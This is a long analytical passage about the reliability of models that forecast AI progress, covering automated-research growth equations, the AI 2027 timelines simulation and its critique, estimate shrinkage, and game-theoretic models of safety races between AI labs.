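Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which extra researchers help but computing power still accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Automated research then accelerates only if a third of r exceeds 1. Estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 give 0.4 to 0.63, so progress fades instead. No value of r is high enough if research needs both inputs in fixed proportions, while the original threshold of r above 1 applies if researchers can fully replace computing power.

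Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which case is closest to the truth. They fitted two versions of the same kind of equation. In the first, researchers and computing power can replace each other. In the second, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, each input is of little use without the other. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on which version is used.

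The hypothesis-only view is strongest here, because none of these figures comes from a test of the growth model. Ho and Whitfill assumed that the equation was right and looked for the values that fit best. They admit that the data can't be used to estimate λ and β separately, and hope only that the ratio is about right. But the 17-month calculation depends on the difference between λ and β. A more realistic equation might not help. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed one that limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill point out that it is harder to estimate.

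Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. A company could randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare how much each group improves the software. Other experiments could measure how much past progress came from better data, or whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Some of these need as much computing power as a leading company's largest training runs, so few organisations could do them. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the matter either, but they expect to learn more from them than from more models.

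### What the companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish data on how much AI speeds up their own research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

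These figures measure how much human work AI can replace, which matters because the growth model assumes that AI eventually replaces all of it. They don't measure how fast progress becomes as a result. If tasks like these made up all research and AI did its 46 per cent instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so research would be at most 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI similarly warned in its September report that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. By August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, but more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in.

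Even a precise measurement of today's speed-up wouldn't reveal r. Suppose AI doubles a company's effective research workforce overnight, the workforce then stays the same size, and λ is 0.7. Progress immediately becomes 1.62 times as fast, whatever β is. β affects the speed-up only as the software improves.

| β | r | Speed of progress at first | Speed once efficiency has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
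| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.62 times the old rate | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.62 times the old rate | 0.81 times |

An observer would have to follow progress through at least one doubling and separate the effect of the workforce from the effect of computing power. OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but notes that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025.

Google DeepMind's October safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was more cautious. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. This is evidence that an explosion had not begun at Google DeepMind, but not that r is below 1, because in the growth model a steadily growing research effort produces steady progress at any value of r. Whether r is above or below 1 matters only once improvements in AI supply the growth in research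 effort.

A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed more impressed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal 2026) reports that he called AI's help in improving AI a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could have helped a great deal with these models without raising the long-run rate of progress. A burst of releases is also weak evidence about that rate, because a company can choose when to release its models. To judge how much AI contributed, an outsider would need an estimate of how the same work would have gone without it.

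Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most: how fast software efficiency is rising inside AI companies, how those companies divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The list illustrates the appeal of the hypothesis-only view, because without a model it would be hard to see why how a company divides its research budget matters more than how many lines of code AI writes.

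### When the test comes too late

The main objection is that waiting for tests may leave too little time to act. Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The most direct test of the growth model is to automate AI research fully and see whether progress accelerates. If it does, anyone who waited for the result will have little time left to use it.

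Not every hypothesis has this problem. Some parts of both models are open to testing now, and others are not.

| Claim | Possible test now | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Competition makes people less careful | Experiments with and without a rival | Whether companies behave the same way |
| Extra researchers can make up for missing chips | Random computing budgets | Whether this holds for millions of AI researchers |
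| r is above 1 | Better company data | Whether it stays there after full automation |
| A careless developer could cause a catastrophe | Studies of smaller incidents | Whether a catastrophe would follow |

A decision-maker who gives a model zero weight still relies on assumptions. In the formula for weight, setting w to 0 means relying entirely on the estimate made without the model. Someone who dismisses the growth model and plans for AI progress to continue at its present pace is also making an untested forecast about fully automated research. To be consistent, a supporter of the hypothesis-only view would have to treat both the model and this forecast as untested.

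But the objection doesn't show that the growth model deserves any particular weight. Anyone can invent a frightening mechanism that nobody can test in time, and a government can't prepare for all of them. A supporter of testing can fairly ask that a model first pass the available tests. The growth model's record on these is mixed. The estimates from papers favour r above 1, the estimate from OpenAI's own inputs is too close to 1 to call, and the correction for computing power could reverse the answer.

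Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, which would partly address both concerns. For example, a government could draft limits on automated research now and bring them into force only if efficiency kept accelerating while computing power did not. It would use the model to help choose this warning sign, then decide whether to act based on measurements. This works only if companies report the right figures and someone can read them quickly enough. Time is also limited for the experiments that would show which warning signs to trust, since OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

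## The view that trends and expert judgement should outweigh models

Supporters of the third view see less need to wait for a test, because they think decision-makers already have better evidence than a toy model: trends measured by METR and others, the opinions of people in the field, and the track record of past forecasts. They think a model can add to this evidence but shouldn't dominate it.

Proponents of this view distrust models partly because modellers make so many free choices that they can get almost any answer, and because a precise result makes the guesses behind it hard to see. They trust broad evidence more because a mistake in one part of it doesn't invalidate the rest.

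### The AI 2027 timelines model

The clearest example is a forecasting model that accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project released the story in April 2025. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and two mainstream Chinese sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried an article about it. Axios' *First look* reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes the interview in which Vance mentioned reading it, and argues that many readers took the story as a warning about competition with China. In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the story's writers, testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project.

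Most of these readers read it for the story, but its technical supplements made it look more rigorous than ordinary fiction. One supplement was a simulation to forecast when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this simulation.

The simpler of its two versions starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 per cent to a case in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is then

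t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n is, t stays below 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. The table applies this result to the two main forecasters, one of whom thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months and the other 10 years. Horizons in the table are in working time, at 167 hours a month.

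| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | If each doubling is 10% shorter | If all doublings take 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 6 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 44.6 months | 17 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 44.8 months | 20 years |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecasters' 80-fold disagreement about the threshold changes the date by less than eight months. Under the same assumption, even an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder in under four years. A Reddit user ran the full simulation, which also includes slower curves, from the same 15-nanosecond start. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

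Titotal accepted that a curve can be a good approximation for a while even if it eventually breaks down, but objected that nothing in the data or the supporting arguments favoured this curve over others. The original version of the simulation treated the 10 per cent figure as exactly known, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the simulation.

To show how weakly the data constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The first was the project's own curve, with each doubling taking 8.4 per cent less time than the one before, the value that fitted best. In the second, growth speeds up more gently. The two fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

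Six stories about AI progress, each with some excuse for ignoring data points that didn't fit, gave an even wider range of arrival dates for a superhuman coder.

| Story | Date with a 1.5-month threshold | Date with a 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The project's curve, with AI also speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
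| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

Other guesses were harder to spot. The forecasters preferred a second version of the simulation, which began with the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The supplement described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, but the forecasters had chosen the curve's ceiling themselves, a third above their estimate of the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve suggested that AI had almost stopped improving. In any case, the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. It used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. The equation for how much AI speeds up research also fitted the past badly. When run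 backwards, it gave a research speed of about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, a much larger increase than the 3 to 30 per cent one forecaster had estimated.

### The replies

Eli Lifland, who helped build the simulation, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, withdrew one of their arguments for shrinking doubling times, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent the simulation's typical output. At first they said the critique wouldn't move their median date much, but Lifland later wrote that it might.

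They still defended the overall approach. They wanted more checks against data, but thought nobody could yet check every factor that matters. They admitted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that doublings should eventually get easier. For instance, they thought going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They rejected a ceiling of about 0.5 on RE-Bench because human solutions already scored 1.

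They also called their simulation the "least bad" timelines model available. Publishing it showed where their estimates came from and let other people criticise and improve it. This made their forecast much easier to check than if an expert had simply named a year. The critique is evidence of this, since titotal found the 10 per cent assumption in their write-up and learned from the public code that the simulation didn't use the RE-Bench curve.

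A model can be the best one available and still deserve almost no weight. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that basing the forecast date on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One is that people strongly disagree about how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. This was titotal's main objection to the 2025 simulation.

### Best available and good enough

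*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) draws the same distinction between the best available model and one that is adequate for its purpose. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which researchers compare models only with other models and know every flaw in them. People stay in model-land when they treat the share of simulation runs with some outcome as its real-world probability.

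How well a forecaster can check a model against reality depends on the task. In a weather-like task, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature, the same model makes hundreds of forecasts and people can compare each one with what happened. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the system may change so much that the next forecast needs a different model. Forecasting when AI will automate its own development is a climate-like task.

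Thompson and Smith also describe a problem they call the hawkmoth effect. If a chaotic system is modelled with slightly wrong equations, the forecast can go badly wrong even when the starting conditions are exactly right. This differs from the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions can lead to a completely different outcome. Forecasters can deal with the butterfly effect by running the model from many slightly different starting points, but more runs of the same equations won't reveal an error in the equations themselves.

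The AI 2027 simulation had a weakness similar to the hawkmoth effect, although the mathematics of that effect doesn't apply directly because the simulation isn't chaotic. The forecasters ran it many times with randomly drawn inputs, which accounted for their uncertainty about those inputs but not for the possibility that the curve had the wrong shape.

Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence for preferring a simple record to a detailed model. Meteorologists could run today's weather models a year ahead, but Thompson and Smith report that the result would contain less information than the range of past temperatures for that time of year. They advise humanitarian organisations on using forecasts, and found that heatwave forecasts in Pakistan were good enough to act on several days ahead. For some other hazards, they expect to tell aid workers to ignore the forecast and rely on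 social and economic information. In their view, using a misleading forecast only because it is the best available "is a nonsense".

For climate-like tasks, they propose using expert judgement about how the model relates to the world. Their example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ninety per cent of the climate models' results for global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range, but the IPCC's scientists judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it.

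Lifland and colleagues now make similar adjustments. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the AI Futures Model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, so he lowered it to 60 per cent. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had with the 2025 simulation.

The climate example only partly supports the view that judgement should outweigh models. The scientists who widened the range had worked on the models, and they kept the range as their starting point. Thompson and Smith say they don't want to discard models.

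### Shrinking an uncertain estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more mathematical argument for caution in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He starts by noting that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars, because three reviews are very little evidence. A sensible reader therefore adjusts the second rating most of the way towards the average restaurant's rating.

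The same reasoning applies to the output of a model. Before looking at the model, the reader has a prior, meaning a range of values they already consider plausible. The model's estimate has a range of possible error. If both ranges follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the model is as likely to err in one direction as the other, then

adjusted estimate = w × (the model's estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average of the prior)

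w = (variance of the prior)/(variance of the prior + variance of the error)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from their average. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The first line has the same form as the earlier formula for weight, but here w depends on how the model's error compares with the spread of the prior.

Suppose a reader expects AI to automate coding in 12 years, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and then sees a model that predicts 3 years.

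| Standard deviation of the model's error | w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.94 | 3.5 years |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 7.5 years |
| 8 years | 0.2 | 10.2 years |
| 16 years | 0.06 | 11.5 years |

Under this formula, a bigger claim has less effect beyond a certain point if its error grows with it. Suppose a prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X. The adjusted estimate is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. Karnofsky contrasts this with giving a wild estimate a fixed 1-in-10,000 chance of being right. Even with a chance that small, a large enough X would still determine the decision.

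Selection is another reason to shrink estimates. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains why the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average: it tends to be an option whose error was favourable. For example, if ten projects are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the project that looks best will on average appear about 1.5 better than it is. Something similar probably happens when the public hears about the most dramatic of many forecasts.

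The formula depends heavily on the prior, which nobody can look up. In the comments, David Barry estimated the average cost of saving a life under different assumptions about how widely health charities vary. He assumed that a published estimate of $100 per life came from the top 5 per cent of charities. The average charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95 per cent differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, but thought the normal distribution was the wrong prior for extreme cases such as catastrophic risks.

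Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usefully put numbers into the formula for most real decisions. He trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics and offered the formula mainly to show why a rough estimate shouldn't settle a decision. Amodei agreed that such figures "are rarely decisive" and thought writing down probabilities makes people more likely to forget the caveats.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

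GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) applies this caution to decision-making. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the question from several perspectives and limits the influence of each according to how robust it seems. Karnofsky roughly defines robustness as how likely a conclusion is to hold up given more information or a better model.

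His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that funds research towards space colonization. A sequence thinker multiplies the space charity's tiny chance of success by an enormous number of future lives. Even after cutting the result by 95 per cent for uncertainty and making several other large deductions, they may find that the space charity still looks better. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in favour of space research, but chooses the vaccination charity because it seems better run, has more support from experts and belongs to a group with a better track record.

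Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions because it limits the damage from one bad guess. In a chain of ten steps, a single step that is far less likely than it seems can ruin the calculation. He adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and prevent any one outlier from dominating. Under cluster thinking, the AI 2027 simulation would count as one perspective among several, and a more dramatic prediction wouldn't give it more weight.

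Karnofsky admits that the cap on influence can give "this charity seems better run" the same weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which is a huge mistake if the second statement is even roughly right. Cluster thinking is also hard to check, since a person can say they see nothing wrong with an argument and still give it little weight. Karnofsky suggests responding with more evidence for the uncertain steps, or with a separate argument for the same conclusion.

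He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even more than it needs cluster thinking, because explicit chains of reasoning produce unconventional ideas and make them easier to discuss. He at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including other people's views on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, because he had underestimated how much research supported them. So he would use models heavily to explore a question, but limit their influence on the final choice.

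### What trends and experts assume

Extrapolating a trend involves some of the same free choices as building a model, and METR's long-run trend is one of titotal's six stories. The forecaster has to choose a functional form and how much of the past to include. If the time horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches 1.5 months in about 2031. METR also found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–25 alone, which would bring the date forward to early 2028. The forecaster can't tell from the data which period is the better guide.

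The trend also needs interpretation. Oliver Habryka, who had helped with *AI 2027*, pointed out that METR's tasks are unusually well specified and that other kinds of work would give very different time horizons. A forecaster needs many more assumptions to get from a one-year time horizon to automated AI research, and those assumptions amount to a model even if nobody writes them down.

The same is true of expert judgement. Habryka thought that people who forecast something this complicated rely on a mental model, and that the published simulation mostly checked whether the story was plausible. Kokotajlo gave the mathematics slightly more weight. The story's date had come from his own median, which he based on informal arguments and a crude early version of one of the models. Later modelling moved that median to 2028. If a panel of such experts agrees with their model, a reader shouldn't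 count the two as independent sources.

Experts can also misjudge what is happening around them. The new method that Lifland and colleagues prefer extrapolates coding uplift, so it needs an estimate of today's uplift. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, meaning that AI made them four times as fast. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo chose 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the excess would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. Under the same assumptions, reaching an uplift of 20 would take 13 months from the employees' figure and 44 months from METR's lowest figure.

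The new method gives roughly the same date as two others, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Such agreement counts for something in Karnofsky's argument, but only to the extent that the errors are independent. Averaging three estimates with independent errors gives a standard deviation 42 per cent smaller than that of a single estimate, but only 7 per cent smaller if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The three methods share much of the same underlying model, and the same people chose the inputs. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

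Priors have a further problem when the process being forecast may be changing. Suppose a forecaster expects the world economy to grow by 3 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A growth model predicts 30 per cent, with an error of 10 points. Shrinkage gives the model a weight, w, of about 0.01, so the forecast rises only to 3.3 per cent. The forecast stays that low almost entirely because the prior's range is narrow, and that range comes from decades when people did the research.

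Suppose the forecaster also allows a 5 per cent chance that AI has changed the process, in which case growth would be around 30 per cent, give or take 10 points. If the model's errors are as described, its prediction is about 26 times as likely in the changed economy as in the ordinary one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then raises the probability of a changed economy from 5 to about 58 per cent, and expected growth becomes 19 per cent.

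But that calculation assumes that the model would probably have predicted lower growth if the economy were going to stay ordinary. If its equations produce explosive growth in either case, its prediction is no evidence about which case we are in. The probability of explosive growth then stays at 5 per cent, and expected growth is about 4.4 per cent.

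## Whether the conclusions survive a change of assumptions

One way to test whether a model's result depends on its equations is to change them and see whether the result still holds. A conclusion that holds under such changes is robust, and the race and growth models differ a lot in how many robust conclusions they have.

### The intersection of independent lies

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Levins turned this check into a method. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists had to simplify, so every model they could use was partly false. Levins therefore suggested studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any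 one of them. He called such a result a robust theorem.

One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. The claim holds in a model with two separate habitats, in one with a continuous range of environments, and in one that includes simple genetics.

His example of a fragile result is the claim that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller average populations. It follows from a standard equation for population growth, but adding steady losses to predators can reverse it. If predators remove 10 per cent of a population each year, a species that could otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year settles at half the number its habitat could support, while one that could grow by 50 per cent settles at four-fifths.

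The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack criticised the method in 1993. Levins restates their argument in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993). If we know that one of the models is true and all of them imply some result, the result must be true. But if all the models are false, or we don't know whether any is true, the fact that they all imply the result doesn't prove it. They may all imply it only because they share a false assumption.

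Levins replied that the models all share a core, and each also has a variable part. If the result stays the same across a wide range of variable parts, it probably follows from the core. Scientists still need observations to find out whether the core is true.

Agreement among models that share an assumption can raise our confidence in their conclusion only so far. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that faster AI development reduces safety and, if it doesn't, a 50 per cent chance that crowded races are more dangerous. Even if a thousand models showed that crowded races are more dangerous whenever speed reduces safety, the probability that they are more dangerous would still be at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent.

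Some philosophers have defended the method by comparing models to independent witnesses, who would be unlikely to agree if they were all wrong. *The epistemic value of independent lies* concludes that this argument fails in most cases, if not all. The comparison fits toy models of AI especially poorly, because later modellers read the earlier papers and reuse their assumptions.

### A race in which firms can respond

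The most surprising result of the 2013 race model was that information about capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous. Each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can cut its own safety but can't wait to see what the rival does next.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which firms can respond. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own development at full speed raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate, b.

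The firms can race, which means always going at full speed, or pace, which means keeping level with safety. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(a − b), but the firms risk disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as an effective hazard, h. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same to the firms as the actual risk, which may rise as capabilities move further ahead of safety. There are three possibilities:

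- **Only racing**, if h is below (1 − g)(a − b). Joint racing is more profitable than joint pacing despite the risk, so at least one firm would abandon any attempt to pace forever.
- **Racing or pacing**, if h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. Both firms would earn more by pacing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)a of growth, so racing is still the best reply to a rival that will race whatever happens.
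- **Only pacing**, if h is above (1 − g)a. The risk is now so high that a leader level with safety gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

Suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year, a rival's racing lowers them by 10 per cent, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The boundaries then fall at yearly disaster risks of 5 and 10 per cent. At 4 per cent the firms race, and at 11 per cent they can settle into pacing without a government telling them to.

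Between those boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from the paper, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both firms stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, so a leader that expects this races.

Pacing can last in this middle range because each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either speeds up. This punishment works only if a firm notices that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider the case where firms can see only each other's deployed models and keep each advance internal for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts.

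The table applies their formula to the example above, assuming a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster | Possible outcomes if firms see everything | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Only racing | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 10.5 months |
| 7% | Racing or pacing | 2 years |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 6 years |
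| 11% | Only pacing | Any delay |

In the middle rows, information about a rival's capability helps keep the race safe, the opposite of what the 2013 model suggests. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This is an argument for the first step in Amodei's proposal, provided the evaluators report on capabilities as well as safety practices.

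The two race models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that the chance to respond reverses the result. The comparison within Fudenberg and Koh's model is better evidence, because only the delay changes. But transparency doesn't guarantee restraint, because it can't sustain pacing when the risk is low. Under a weaker definition of equilibrium, racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk if there is any delay. Nobody has measured h, a or b for real companies, so we don't know which row of the table applies to them.

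In the model, a higher hazard also favours pacing over racing, as does faster safety research. But this assumes that firms know how dangerous their technology is. A firm that put the risk at 4 per cent when it was 11 per cent would race when it should have slowed down.

### Other models of the same race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) stays closer to the 2013 model. States trade safety against performance, and a disaster affects all of them. It adds decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

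In this model, states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover that they are close. Overall, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the lead, so that race is as decisive as possible. This may explain much of its pessimistic result about public information. Making the race less decisive could therefore change that result, even if the players still had no chance to respond.

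Enmity has a more consistent effect across models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state would deploy a technology before knowing how to make it safe. If two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. It may use the technology before catching up if hostility and its own capability are both higher. Both this model and the 2013 model therefore support efforts to reduce hostility, although this one is about when to deploy and the 2013 model is about how many precautions to take.

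Most of the models also suggest that more rivals make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

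A policy's effect can reverse at that critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. A regulator who wanted to limit computing power would therefore need to know which side that is, as well as whether extra rivals raise or lower the risk. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't be used to study this question because it always has two firms.

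### How large is the effect of racing?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers one of the few numerical answers. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Each lab keeps the share it picks for capability research throughout the takeoff, which runs from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they agreed on the share that best served their joint interests, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

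The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs, which Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The 69 months are a result, and they show how strong the effect is in this model. With x for the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research, the takeoff lasts T months, where

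2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) × √(50/x)

Halving x from 50 to 25 delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. To stretch the takeoff to 69 months, x has to fall to about 0.06. The common rule therefore starts close to a halt in capability research, which is much stricter than the durations alone might suggest.

Gan also separates two reasons for racing. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but that figure depends on the order of removal, because the two reasons reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. If the takeoff takes less than about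 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the labs never choose the 50 per cent share that Gan assumed, however strong the competition.

Even the claim that slowing down reduces risk has an exception. In the main version of Gan's model, danger comes both from training a new model and from having a capable one in use, and slowing down helps because safety research has more time to make each later stage less dangerous. If all the danger came from use, at a rate that didn't depend on capability, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure.

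In Gan's model, as in the others, adding labs makes each lab race harder, and total risk also rises in the cases Gan calculated. But Gan uses "openness" in yet another sense, to mean that labs publish their capability findings. If every lab did so immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added, so all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

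The models differ most on what one cautious company can achieve. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals only partly match it. All the companies commit to fixed shares, so none can promise to be careful only as long as the others are. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company's slowdown can lead to lasting restraint by both.

The same difference affects how to judge the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. If the audits also showed how fast the companies' internal models were improving, Fudenberg and Koh's model would be a reason to expect more from the audits.

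All of these models assume that going faster costs safety or adds danger, and that a developer gains by being ahead. Their agreement about the effect of extra rivals is good evidence of what those assumptions imply, but only weak evidence that they are true. None of them represents Amodei's race to the top, in which a company's safety record helps it recruit. If that effect were strong enough, extra rivals might compete on safety.

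### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The standard growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, has a similar hidden assumption that growth either stays at most exponential or reaches a mathematical singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, shows that this sharp division comes from raising A to a power.

Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀:

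t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*. Otherwise, A keeps growing but is finite at every date. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^p whenever p is above 1, but infinite for f(A) = A log A. With A log A, the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. For example, if A grows from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10 million billion after four.

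Ord gives a reason why research might follow this equation. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and because they learn from one another, each one's productivity is proportional to log A. Their total output is then proportional to A log A. He admits that few functions fall between those that lead to exponential growth and those that lead to a singularity. Even A(log A)^1.01 leads to a singularity, and growth could fall back below exponential if ideas get harder to find.

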